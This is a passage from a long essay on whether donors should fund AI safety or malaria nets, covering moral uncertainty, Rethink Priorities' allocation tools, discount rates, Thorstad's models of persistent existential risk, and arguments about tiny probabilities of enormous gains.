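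Karnofsky's other argument combines the two reasons. He imagines people with different values making an agreement before they know how much money each will have. They might agree that anyone who ends up far richer than the rest will put some money into everyone's favourite causes. If ten times the money achieves only twice as much, a rich person who divides her money among ten causes does half as much for her own cause as she could have, while the other nine gain far more than they otherwise would. Each person therefore has good reason to accept the agreement in advance. The argument does not require a common moral scale, but it depends on steeply diminishing returns. If ten times the money achieved ten times as much, the rich person's cause would lose 90% of its benefit.

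### What happens when donors put numbers in

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises donors, has built several tools that turn these ideas into calculations. In its Moral Parliament Tool, users choose moral views and decide how many delegates each one gets. Each view has settings for who matters, whether future people count, how preventing harm compares with creating benefits, what makes a life or a society good, and how much risk is acceptable. The tool then scores 19 hypothetical projects under each view, accounting for the size of their effects and their chances of failing or backfiring, and users pick a rule for combining the scores.

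Rethink Priorities used a 2019 survey to build a parliament that roughly represents the effective altruism movement. About two-thirds of its delegates were utilitarian, and it chose among nine projects in global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risk. Following the most likely moral view favoured work on catastrophic risks. Maximising expected choiceworthiness divided the money between AI and shrimp welfare, and ranked-choice voting favoured shrimp welfare. The moral marketplace and Nash bargaining spread the money most widely. Marcus Davis, who heads Rethink Priorities, tried other credences in *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments* (2025). He found that with the same beliefs, different rules could give at least 75% of the money to any one of the three causes. Adding one project substantially changed the result of the Borda count.

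The organisation's Portfolio Builder deals with a different kind of uncertainty. According to the EA Forum, users enter cost-effectiveness estimates and choose how quickly returns diminish and an attitude to risk, and the tool finds the best division of the budget. Davis reports that small amounts of risk aversion can change the results dramatically, usually in favour of global health and animals.

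Donor Compass, a newer tool, compares real funds. Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* gives worked examples based on data from March 2026. The examples use two worldviews with the same moral weights, which place some value on people more than 500 years from now and none on animals. The risk-neutral worldview takes the estimates at face value, while the sceptical one gives less and less weight to results above the 97.5th percentile and none to those above the 99.9th.

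| Credences | Rule | Budget | Recommended split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% risk-neutral | None needed | $10 million | 100% biosecurity |
| 100% risk-neutral | None needed | $100 million | 60% biosecurity, 40% nuclear risk |
| 100% sceptical | None needed | $10 million | 100% GiveWell |
| 80% sceptical, 20% risk-neutral | Shares by credence | $10 million | 80% GiveWell, 20% biosecurity |
| 80% sceptical, 20% risk-neutral | Expected choiceworthiness | $10 million | 100% biosecurity |
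| 30% sceptical, 70% risk-neutral | Shares by credence | $100 million | 40% biosecurity, 30% nuclear risk, 30% GiveWell |

The AI safety fund gets nothing in any of these cases. On the risk-neutral worldview it scores about 10³⁰, which is a tenth of the biosecurity fund's score but still far more than GiveWell's 20,000. On the sceptical worldview it scores about −3 × 10³¹, because the fund is expected to do harm once the best simulated outcomes are removed. Maximising expected choiceworthiness usually favours long shots, but it can also give enormous weight to the risk that they backfire. With 80% credence in the sceptical worldview, it would count heavily against the AI fund.

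In May 2026 Rethink Priorities began using the model to allocate other people's donations through its Cross-Cause Fund. The launch announcement describes 14 worldviews and nine rules for combining them, while Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* lists six rules. Because the organisation is unsure which rule is correct, it also gives each rule a credence and averages their recommendations. Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the first distribution was more than $700,000.

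The fund's allocation still depends on personal judgement. Davis reduced the estimates for all the non-AI funds by 40% to allow for the chance that AI makes other work less effective. He chose that figure after informally asking several people. In the discussion of Rethink Priorities' launch announcement, he wrote that raising the reduction to 90% would not send much more money to AI safety. One reader objected that the researchers' earlier work leaned towards animals and catastrophic risks, and that this leaning could affect hundreds of small choices. Davis replied that the assumptions are public, so critics can point to any they think are wrong.

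### Arbitrary shares and wasteful splits

Proportional division requires credences that nobody can measure. A donor may be unable to say whether her credence in the future view is 10% or 20%, but the difference determines where $100 million goes. Coefficient Giving says it has no precise formula for balancing its worldviews. In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, Sempere (2023) objects that when representatives of different causes negotiate over money, the result depends on things like bargaining skill and stubbornness. He suspects a funder would often do better to ask how much she values results in one cause compared with another, and then aim for the greatest total value.

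Sempere's approach would prevent some clear mistakes. Suppose the last $10,000 in the poverty budget saves one child, while the last $10,000 in the AI budget saves five people alive today in expectation. If the donor cares equally about all of them, moving money to AI safety is better even on the poverty view. When future generations are included, though, his approach requires her to compare the scales of different moral views, which she was trying to avoid by dividing the money.

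Splitting can also be worse than another option on every view the donor takes seriously. In an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, Jane is equally torn between a view on which creating happy people is good and a view on which creating anyone is wrong. If she gives half her money to a fertility charity and half to a contraception charity, the effects cancel out. Both views favour giving everything to malaria nets over this split, and in the moral marketplace their representatives would agree to fund the nets. Similarly, a funder who paid for one campaign to speed up AI and another to slow it down might achieve less, on either campaign's aims, than if she had bought nets.

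Projects that need a minimum amount of money cause another problem. Suppose the AI grant achieves nothing unless it gets the full $1 billion. Giving 90% of the money to nets and 10% to the grant then scores only 9 on both the poverty view and the future view. The donor could instead hold a lottery with a 90% chance that all the money goes to nets and a 10% chance that it all goes to the grant. This is better on both views, with an expected score of 9.1 on the poverty view and 109 on the future view. Many people dislike leaving moral decisions to chance, and Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant disagree among themselves about whether it is acceptable in a case where someone's life is at stake.

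The outcome of bargaining also depends on which decisions the donor considers together. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt in which Jenny must decide whether to kill one person to save two, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. She finds utilitarianism and common-sense morality equally plausible. Extinction risk matters far more on the utilitarian view, and not killing matters far more on the common-sense view. If she considers both choices together, the two views can trade, so she refuses to kill and funds work on extinction risk. If she considers them separately, no such trade is possible.

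People who give small amounts have less reason to divide their donations. Karnofsky did not think worldview diversification made sense for someone who gives $100 or even $100,000 a year, because such a donor hardly affects the value of the next dollar in any cause. Jane's reason for splitting her fortune, however, is moral doubt, which would apply equally to a gift of $100. But *The train to crazy town*, an EA Forum post, includes the argument that a small donor may best balance society's spending as a whole by giving everything to the cause that others most neglect. The discussion there extends this argument to Coefficient Giving, whose grants of over $1 billion in 2025 were about 0.001% of world output. That comparison understates its influence on AI safety, where one large funder can use up many of the best opportunities and so has a reason to diversify that a small donor lacks.

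## Whether later lives should count for less

Someone who gives weight to future generations still has to decide whether lives count for less the later they come. Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest yearly discount on later people's welfare would defeat their argument. Economists routinely discount future benefits, but mostly for reasons unrelated to the value of a life.

### The Ramsey rule

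The usual formula comes from a model that the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey published in 1928:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which future benefits, measured in money, count for less than the same benefits today. Pure time preference, δ, is the part of r that discounts welfare merely because it comes later. Consumption per person grows at the yearly rate g, and η is again how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer (at η = 1, a dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich).

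The rule comes from comparing an extra dollar now with an extra dollar in *t* years. By then consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gt), so the dollar adds only e^(−ηgt) times as much welfare as a dollar now. Pure time preference multiplies that by e^(−δt), so the combined factor is e^(−(δ + ηg)t).

The best-known dispute over these numbers concerns climate change. Nicholas Stern, in a review for the British government, urged rapid cuts in emissions, while the American economist William Nordhaus favoured slower ones. Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, traces the disagreement almost entirely to their discount rates:

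Stern: 0.1% + 1 × 1.3% = 1.4%

Nordhaus: 1% + 2 × 2% = 5%

Damage of $1 million a century from now is worth about $247,000 today at Stern's discount rate and about $6,700 at Nordhaus's. Pure time preference explains only 0.9 of the 3.6 percentage points between the two rates. The rest comes from ηg, which depends on how rich future people will be and how much good an extra dollar would do them.

### Why growth does not discount lives

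The ηg term is a reason to help poor people now rather than their richer successors. If incomes grow by 2% a year, people who live on $700 a year today will have successors who live on about $1,900 in 50 years. With η at 1, an extra dollar will then do a little over a third as much good as it does today. But this discount assumes that everyone's income grows at the average rate. Someone who still lives on $700 in 2076 would gain as much from a dollar as someone who lives on $700 today.

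Growth does not make a death matter less, because a year of life is no less valuable to a person who has more money. British practice reflects this. For many years the Treasury's standard rate was 3.5%, made up of 0.5% for pure time preference, 2% for growth (ηg) and 1% for catastrophic risk, but it discounted health at only 1.5%, leaving out ηg. Freeman and Groom (2026), who explain this in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, would rather express health in money, let its value rise by about 2% a year as incomes grow, and then apply the standard rate. Under the old rates, a year of health 50 years from now counts for just under half as much as one today on either method.

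Analysts give later deaths too little weight if they discount lives at the full rate without raising the value of a life over time. Shulman and Thornley's 7% discount rate roughly halves the benefits of their package of safety measures, to $646 billion. At Britain's old discount rate for health, the benefits would be $1.09 trillion.

### What a small rate does to the far future

Pure time preference does apply to lives. The table shows how much a life counts, compared with one today, at four different rates.

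| Years from now | 0.1% a year | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.007 | 0.00005 | 0.000000002 |

Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate, 10¹⁴ future people, equals 100 million births a year for a million years. Discounting those lives at a rate of pure time preference δ per year gives them the same total weight as about 100 million ÷ δ present lives. At 1%, that is 10 billion lives instead of 100 trillion.

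The next table adds the 8 billion people alive now and keeps Greaves and MacAskill's other figures, including 0.025 lives saved per $100 spent on malaria nets.

| Pure time preference | Future lives, after discounting | Lives saved per $100 of AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 trillion | 100 |
| 0.1% | 100 billion | 0.11 |
| 0.5% | 20 billion | 0.028 |
| 1% | 10 billion | 0.018 |
| 2% | 5 billion | 0.013 |

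Nets do better at any discount rate above about 0.6% a year. A much larger future population makes little difference if most of those people live in the very distant future. At 1% a year, 10²⁴ people living 10,000 years from now would together count for far less than one person alive today.

### The dispute over pure time preference

Ramsey and the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick both rejected pure time preference. Curing a headache does the same good in any year, if the sufferer and the circumstances are the same. Discounting lives has implications that are hard to accept, even at low rates. At 1% a year, a Roman 2,000 years ago should have thought the death of one contemporary as bad as the deaths of 485 million people today.

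The economist Tyler Cowen gave another argument. Suppose Sarah could live either in this century or in the next. If her life would go slightly better in the next, and nobody else's life would change, it seems better for her to live later. But at a discount rate of 1% a year, a life that starts a century later has to be 2.7 times as good to count for as much.

People who discount later lives must also decide how much past lives count. If earlier lives always count for more, a death from the Black Death was worse than a similar death today. If they discount only the future, their judgements change as time passes. Greaves imagines Ben, who values a doughnut 60% less for each day he has to wait. On Monday he prefers one doughnut on Tuesday, worth 0.4 to him, to two on Wednesday, worth 0.32 together. By Wednesday he values a doughnut on either day equally and regrets his choice, although he has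 learned nothing new. People usually regard such foreseeable regret as irrational, though it is a milder fault than making a plan one knows one will try to reverse.

The economist Kenneth Arrow defended pure time preference by comparing it with loyalty to family. He suggested that since ordinary morality lets parents favour their own children over strangers, it may also let people favour their own generation. Cowen and Parfit, however, argued that valuing later welfare equally does not require people to maximise total welfare, just as a mother can pay for her child's holiday without believing that other children matter less.

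Arrow's comparison is also a poor fit for a donor choosing between malaria nets and AI safety. She probably has no special tie to the children in Congo, and if such ties should guide her giving, she has a reason to spend the money at home. Ties also don't weaken at a steady yearly rate, since few people feel closer to strangers who will live in 2200 than to those who will live in 2300.

Arrow also worried that people without pure time preference would have to save far too much. Under plausible-looking assumptions, he calculated that they should save more than two-thirds of their income for later generations. A simple model gives a similar result. If savings earn a constant return *i*, the best share of income to save is

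(1 − δ/i) / η

With no pure time preference (δ at zero) and η at 1.5, the share of income to be saved is two-thirds, whatever return savings earn. Raising δ to 1%, with a return of 5%, lowers the share to 53%. Raising η to 2 instead, with δ still at zero, lowers it to 50%. Someone who finds Arrow's result absurd can therefore conclude that extra income loses its value faster than he assumed, and several economists have done so. Besides, his worry is about people giving up income so that richer people can have more, whereas work against extinction aims to keep people alive.

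Other economists argue that a democratic government should respect the choices people make between consuming now and consuming more later, as shown by interest rates. But lenders and borrowers are mostly deciding about their own money, and nobody born in 2200 takes part. Interest rates also depend on expected growth, so they do not measure impatience alone.

People may be less impatient about health than about money. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, one contributor points out that nobody can save or trade health like money, and thinks many people would accept slightly worse health today to be healthier later in life. Even if the public does prefer benefits sooner, a private donor has no duty to follow that preference.

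Another argument for discounting is technical. If the future never ends, the total welfare in it may be infinite, and comparing totals then cannot show which of two futures is better. Discounting keeps the total finite. Allowing for a small chance of extinction each year also keeps the expected total finite, without assuming that later lives matter less.

### What experts recommend

*Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) reports a 2014 survey of scholars who had published on discounting in leading economics journals. It uses 197 responses from the 627 people approached. The survey asked for advice on public projects with effects lasting more than a century. The median recommended discount rate was 2%, and answers ranged from 0 to 10%. More than three-quarters of respondents found 2% acceptable.

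Respondents agreed much less about pure time preference. The most common answer was zero, and 38% gave 0.1% or less, but the median was 0.5%, the mean 1.1% and the highest 8%. On Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate, AI safety and nets come out almost equal at the median rate, while AI safety keeps its full advantage at a rate of zero.

Philosophers who later answered the same questions also favoured a long-run rate of about 2%. But one expert may reach 2% with no pure time preference and 2% for ηg, while another reaches it with 1% for each. They would give the same advice about a railway, but the argument from the far future fails only on the second expert's view.

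Freeman and Groom, who reviewed Britain's rate in 2026, recommended a pure time preference of 0.5% but reported that good evidence on the public's preferences is scarce. An expert survey is reasonable guidance for a finance ministry that needs a number, but economists have no special authority on whether a death in 2500 matters less than one today.

### The chance that nobody will exist

A future benefit may also count for less because nobody might be alive to receive it. If humanity has a constant chance *h* of dying out each year, people will still exist in *t* years with probability e^(−ht). Weighting benefits by this probability has the same mathematical form as pure time preference. Stern's 0.1% rate allows for this risk and implies about a 10% chance of extinction within a century.

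Britain's discount rate includes 1% a year for catastrophic risk. If that figure stood for extinction alone, it would imply a 63% chance of extinction within a century. According to Freeman and Groom, it combined existential risk with the risks that individuals die and that projects become obsolete, in unspecified amounts. They would keep the figure but treat it as a premium for projects whose benefits rise and fall with the economy.

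The chance of extinction affects how likely people are to exist in 2200, but if they do exist, their lives count in full. Evidence about asteroids or AI can change our estimate of that chance, *h*, but it is not evidence about whether later suffering matters less.

AI safety work aims to lower this probability, *h*. If *h* is 0.2% a year, humanity has an 82% chance of surviving the next century. Halving *h* raises that chance to 90%. An analyst who used the same *h* as the discount rate with and without the work would miss its main benefit.

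The allowance for extinction should also appear only once in a calculation. Greaves and MacAskill's expected numbers of future people already include the possibility that humanity dies out early, so discounting them again for extinction would count the same risk twice. However, surviving the present danger is worth less if the risk of extinction stays high afterwards.

### Rates that fall over time

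The economist Martin Weitzman showed that when we are unsure which discount rate is right, the effective rate falls as we look further ahead, because we should average the weights that the possible rates give to future benefits, not the rates themselves. If annual rates of 1% and 5% are equally likely, the average weight on a benefit 100 years away is about 0.19, which is equivalent to a constant rate of about 1.7% rather than 3%.

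| Years from now | Weight at 1% | Weight at 5% | Average weight | Single rate with the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 2.8% |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.007 | 0.19 | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | almost 0 | 0.00002 | 1.1% |

At a 5% discount rate, a benefit a century away is worth almost nothing, so the average depends almost entirely on the chance that the lower rate is right.

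Moral doubt about pure time preference has a similar effect. If a donor has 90% credence in a rate of 1% and 10% credence in zero, a life in the far future counts for at least a tenth of a life today. On Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate, AI safety saves about ten lives per $100 in expectation, 400 times as many as nets. To prefer nets, she would have to be more than 99.99% sure that the rate is 1% and not zero. This result assumes that she maximises expected choiceworthiness. If she instead split her budget between the views in proportion to her credence in each, only 10% of the money would move to AI safety.

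Freeman and Groom tested the case for falling discount rates against British consumption from 1830 to 2025. Ordinary variation in growth was too small and too short-lived to lower the rate much. They found a strong decline only after allowing that growth might settle at a lower level for a long time. They recommend lowering the risk-free part of the rate by 0.75 percentage points over a century. Beyond about 125 years they would use no standard rate, because tiny changes in the assumptions then have enormous effects on the result.

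### What governments and GiveWell use

Britain's old discount rate was 3.5% a year for the first 30 years, 3.0% from then until year 75, and 2.5% after that, according to HM Treasury. Since 2018, the Treasury has limited these calculations to 125 years. The government lowered the headline rate to 3% in autumn 2026. It accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part (University of York, 2026).

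Freeman and Groom propose a lower discount rate for projects that do most good when society is in severe trouble, such as preparing for pandemics. The rate would start at 1.5% and fall to 0.75%. At those rates, £1 million of benefits a century from now is worth about £340,000 today, compared with £78,000 on their schedule for ordinary projects. AI safety might qualify for the lower rate, since it is meant to prevent disasters. The case is weaker if the disaster would come after AI had made people much richer, because the proposal relies on help being worth more to a society that has become poor.

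The United States has moved in the opposite direction. In 2023 the Biden administration lowered the default discount rate for judging regulations from 3% to 2%, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. President Trump then restored the 2003 guidance by executive order, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*.

*Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) did the same for federal programmes by bringing back guidance from 1992. OIRA, the White House's regulatory office, uses a 7% discount rate to compare the costs and savings of deregulation (*Accounting Methods under EO 14192*). A benefit of $1 million in 50 years is worth about $372,000 today at 2%, $228,000 at 3% and $34,000 at 7%. These rates are for money, so they don't support the idea that later lives matter less.

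GiveWell has used a discount rate of 4% a year for future income gains. The rate reflects rising incomes, other benefits that compound over time, and doubt about whether the gains will last, but includes no pure time preference. At 4%, an income gain 20 years away counts for a little under half as much as the same gain today. This affects the estimated benefit of bed nets through higher incomes later in life, but makes almost no difference to the value of preventing deaths in the next few years.

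### A catastrophe within twenty years

If the danger from AI comes soon, discounting has little effect on the case for reducing it for the sake of people alive now. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a death 20 years from now counts for 0.82 of a death today. To match GiveWell's programmes, $1 billion of AI safety work would then have to reduce extinction risk by about 31 in a million, compared with 25 in a million without discounting. At 2% a year, it would have to reduce the risk by about 37 in a million.

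Discounting changes her answer even less if she counts years of life. Her break-even is then about 46 in a million without discounting and about 50 in a million at 1% a year. The figures are close because discounting reduces the weight of both the catastrophe, which is 20 years away, and the last decades in the life of a child whom a net saves. Doubts about the size of the risk, or about how much of it $1 billion would remove, can easily change her answer by a factor of ten or more.

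## How much survival is worth when risks persist and effects are hard to foresee

A donor who counts later lives in full still has to estimate how many there would be if humanity survived this century. Greaves and MacAskill's lowest figure, 10¹⁴, assumes that humanity lasts another million years. If every later century is as dangerous as this one, humanity probably won't last that long, and preventing a catastrophe now would extend its survival by much less.

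### Thorstad's model

The philosopher David Thorstad works out how much less in *High risk, low reward*, starting from a model by Toby Ord. Suppose that each century of human life has the value *v*, that humanity has the same chance *r* of dying out in every century, and that nothing of value happens afterwards. Humanity survives one century with probability 1 − r, two with probability (1 − r)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is

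v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v(1 − r)/r

With a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth 4v. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999v.

Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Survival is worth v for this century and v(1 − r)/r for the later ones, or v/r in total. The gain is

fr × v/r = fv

Halving a 20% risk therefore adds 0.5v, and so does halving a 2% risk, because halving the larger risk removes more risk but protects a shorter expected future. Even removing this century's risk entirely adds only v, the value of one more century.

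Reducing risk by a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher. A reduction of one percentage point is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20% per century and v when it is 1%. Thorstad points out that people who argue for work on existential risk by saying the risk is high, as many often do, may be helping their opponents. This applies only to the argument from later generations, since a one-point reduction saves the same number of present people whatever the starting risk. A high risk may also be easier to reduce.

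If 10 billion people live in each century and the risk of extinction stays at 20% per century, preventing extinction this century saves about 50 billion lives in expectation. To save as many lives per dollar as GiveWell's programmes, $1 billion of AI safety work must then lower this century's risk by 4 in a million, compared with 25 in a million if only people alive now count. Greaves and MacAskill assume that $1 billion lowers the risk by 10 in a million. At that rate, AI safety work saves a life for about $2,000, half their figure for bed nets. With 10¹⁴ future people instead of 50 billion, it would do 4,000 times as much good per dollar as nets.

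Thorstad tries several ways to restore the larger figure. If the value of a century grows with the square of the number of centuries that have passed, cutting this century's risk by 10% adds 4.5v when the risk is 20%, but almost 50,000v when it is 0.2%. Halving the risk from 20% to 10% in this and every later century raises the value of the future only from 4v to 9v.

### The time of perils

Reducing this century's risk is worth far more if the danger soon passes. On the "time of perils" hypothesis, existential risk is high for a short period and very low afterwards. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in each later one, survival is worth 1,000v, made up of v for this century and 999v for later ones. Halving this century's risk raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, which adds 100v, 200 times as much as when the risk stays at 20%. The donor's break-even falls to 0.02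 in a million.

When the dangerous period lasts *N* centuries and the later risk is *q*, the gain is

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − q)/q

The table gives the value of halving a 20% risk in this century alone.

| Dangerous centuries, including this one | Later risk of 1% a century | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10v | 100v | 1,000v |
| 2 | 8.1v | 80v | 800v |
| 5 | 4.4v | 41v | 410v |
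| 10 | 1.8v | 14v | 135v |
| 20 | 0.6v | 1.9v | 15v |
| 50 | 0.5v | 0.5v | 0.5v |

For survival now to be worth a great deal, the danger has to pass within a few centuries, and the later risk has to be very low. Thorstad compares a long dangerous period to facing a 20% chance of dying on each day of the coming year. Someone in that position would do better to enjoy the time left than to spend it making today safer.

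The astronomer Carl Sagan thought civilisations acquire the power to destroy themselves before they acquire the wisdom to handle it. Ord hopes humanity will become more prudent, patient and united, much as a person does when growing up. Thorstad doubts this would be enough. A world government would have twenty times as many people to protect as a country with 5% of the world's population, so preventing extinction would be up to twenty times as important to it. But the risk has to fall 200-fold to get from 20% to 0.1%. This comparison is loose, because twenty times the concern might reduce the risk by much more or much less than a factor of twenty.

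Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020) argues on economic grounds that existential risk could rise and later fall, as some kinds of pollution have done. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but objects that the model treats consumption as the source of the danger, whereas engineered viruses and rogue AI come from new technology. The model also assumes that society divides its resources well, but in practice each country would rather let others pay for the world's safety.

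Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and volcanoes. But Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes over the next century at 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 from all causes. An AI that had taken over the Earth would probably not spare a colony on Mars.

Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that matters most to AI safety funders, that AI itself ends the dangerous period. Nick Bostrom has suggested that a single power with superintelligent AI could manage all the other risks. It might detect new pathogens early and stop anyone from building dangerous weapons. Learning to control such systems might also be a problem humanity has to solve only once. If so, AI safety work would reduce the present danger and help bring about the safe period that makes survival so valuable.

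However, companies will keep replacing AI systems with new ones, and a method that controls one generation may fail on the next. Several rival powers with obedient AI could still fight a war. A single power strong enough to prevent every catastrophe could also become the permanent dictatorship that longtermists fear. The argument works only if control of AI lasts and those who hold it use it well, and nobody has evidence about how likely that is.

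But reducing the risk can be worth a lot even to a donor who thinks a time of perils is unlikely. If she has 10% credence that the risk will fall to 0.1% after this century and 90% credence that it will stay at 20%, halving this century's risk is worth about 10v in expectation, about 20 times what it is worth if she is sure the risk will persist. Permanent danger is not the obvious default either. Humans survived for hundreds of thousands of years before they had weapons that could kill everyone, so anyone who thinks the risk is 20% now already believes that it has risen sharply.

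A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an EA Forum version of Thorstad's paper, adds that engineers routinely make machines thousands of times less likely to fail. That is some reason to expect large reductions in existential risk, although nobody can test a civilisation until it breaks, as engineers can with an aircraft.

A similar reply concerns the 0.1% yearly risk of extinction in Stern's climate review. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad's work, calculates that at this rate humanity has less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. The critique cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks Stern's figure is at least ten times too high. If yearly risks of 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely, humanity's expected survival is 5,500 years, compared with 1,000 at Stern's rate alone. Adding even a 1% chance that the yearly risk is one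 in a million adds almost another 10,000 years. Expected survival therefore depends mostly on the most optimistic possibilities, even when they are unlikely.

### Thorstad's three mistakes

Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that published estimates overstate the value of survival because they mishandle cumulative risk, background risk and population growth.

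Bostrom multiplied 10¹⁶ future lives by a one-in-100-million reduction in cumulative risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe over a long period, and got 100 million lives. But to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting the billion years he assumes, humanity would have to keep the risk below about two in a million in every century. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20%, about 100,000 times higher. Bostrom's apparently tiny reduction therefore requires very low risk for ten million centuries, most of which nobody alive today can influence.

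Bostrom could correctly reply that a small reduction in this century's risk is worth as much as he claimed if humanity can expect 10¹⁶ more lives once it survives the century. But that expectation assumes that the "time of perils", a period of unusually high risk, will end soon.

Background risk is the danger that remains after a donor has reduced one threat. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie (2017) estimated the cost-effectiveness of spending $250 billion on biosecurity to lower the risk of extinction from biological causes by 1%. They put the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved if that risk is between 0.005% and 0.014% per century. When Thorstad includes a total existential risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the spending reduces biological risk only in this century, the cost is $35,000 to $100,000. Thorstad estimates that the best global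 health programmes cost about $100 per year of life.

Thorstad's correction matters less for AI safety if AI accounts for most of the total risk and if control of AI, once achieved, lasts. It matters a great deal if humanity would still face equally dangerous engineered pandemics and wars after preventing an AI takeover. The biosecurity result also depends on the assumption that $250 billion removes only 1% of the biological risk.

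Thorstad's third criticism is that estimates of the future population usually count the people the Earth or the galaxy could support, rather than the people who will be born. Demographers expect the population to peak at no more than 11 or 12 billion by 2100 and then decline. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. With 30 billion future people, the donor's break-even is about 5 in a million, even if nothing ever threatens humanity again.

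Geruso and Spears extend a trend of a few decades over many centuries, and fertility could recover. Groups that have large families may become a larger share of the population, although Thorstad notes that their children often choose smaller families and that birth rates are falling in these groups too. Conscious computer programs could also copy themselves far faster than people have children. Thorstad accepts that such minds could make the future population very large, and leaves readers to judge an argument for putting the safety of those minds ahead of people's.

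These corrections can reduce the value of survival by factors of thousands or more, but some estimates of that value are so high that it would still be very large. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply to the paper, cites an estimate of 10⁵² future people. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance of such a future gives 10⁴⁰ expected lives. A defender of the far-future argument can therefore accept most of Thorstad's claims and still put future generations first, if she is willing to act on very small probabilities.

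### Tiny chances of enormous gains

In Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging" (2009), an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. However unlikely Pascal thinks this is, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet. *Introduction to Expected Value Fanaticism* describes a potion that almost certainly kills the drinker but has a one-in-a-billion chance of giving them a happy life of a trillion years. Almost nobody would drink it, even though it offers 1,000 years of life in expectation.

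Fanaticism is the implication that any chance of a good, however tiny, is better than a certain modest good, provided the uncertain good is large enough. Most people take that as a reason to reject any theory that leads to it. In *In defence of fanaticism*, Wilkinson argues that rejecting fanaticism is worse than accepting it. One of his examples compares spending $2,000 to save someone from malaria with certainty and spending it on research with a minute chance of creating infinitely many happy lives.

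He begins with an argument from Nick Beckstead. Saving 10 billion lives with a probability of 99.9999% seems better than saving one life for certain. Saving vastly more lives with a very slightly lower probability seems better still. After about 14 million such steps, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million. If each step is an improvement, that last gamble is better than saving one life for certain.

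Beckstead and Teruji Thomas develop this into a paradox in "A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values" (2021). A person must either accept every step, and so give up a certain good for an almost hopeless gamble; stop at some point, and so refuse a gain of any size because of a tiny extra risk; or deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Wilkinson grants that refusing one of the steps can look less strange than fanaticism, so he adds other arguments. Suppose a donor would give up one certain life, but never a billion certain lives, for a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving some enormous number. If we multiply all the stakes in the choice she accepts by a billion, we get a choice she refuses, although every life still matters equally. She can avoid this inconsistency only by treating two almost identical probabilities as if they were vastly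 different.

Some economists avoid fanaticism by capping how much value an outcome can have, so that extra lives add less and less. Whether a gamble is worth taking then depends on how many good lives there have already been. A donor might have to find out how well people lived in ancient Egypt before choosing between bed nets and AI safety. Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends a version of this argument against more recent objections.

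Others propose ignoring very small probabilities altogether. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon set the limit at 1 in 10,000. But many small risks can add up to a large one. An American has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in a car accident over ten years, or about 1 in 4 million on any given day. If she judged each day separately and ignored every chance below 1 in a million, she would never have a reason to wear a seat belt. The risk would be large enough to count if she judged the ten years together. The rule gives no reason to choose one period over the other.

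Bradley Monton argues that people may ignore small chances because they live only once. A person can expect long shots to succeed only by taking a great many of them, and nobody lives long enough for that. Wilkinson replies that this argument works better for choices about one's own life than for moral choices, because countless people make moral choices and some of their long shots will succeed.

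### Whether AI safety is a long shot

The risk of an AI catastrophe is too large for these objections to apply to it directly. In the surveys, AI researchers put it at several per cent, and even Greaves and MacAskill's deliberately cautious figure of 1 in 1,000 is higher than some risks people insure their houses against.

A single donor's effect is much smaller. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $100 spent on AI safety has a one in a trillion chance of preventing a catastrophe, while $100 spent on nets at $4,100 per life has about a 1 in 41 chance of saving someone. A strict rule against acting on tiny chances would therefore exclude small gifts to AI safety.

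Under the same rule, no one would vote in a large country, because one vote almost never changes the result. If a million donors give $1,000 each and all ignore their own small effects, they also ignore what their combined $1 billion can do. It makes more sense to judge the whole programme and then ask whether one more gift improves it. If all the AI safety work of the next decade lowered the risk by one percentage point, each donor would be paying for part of a 1 in 100 chance of saving everyone.

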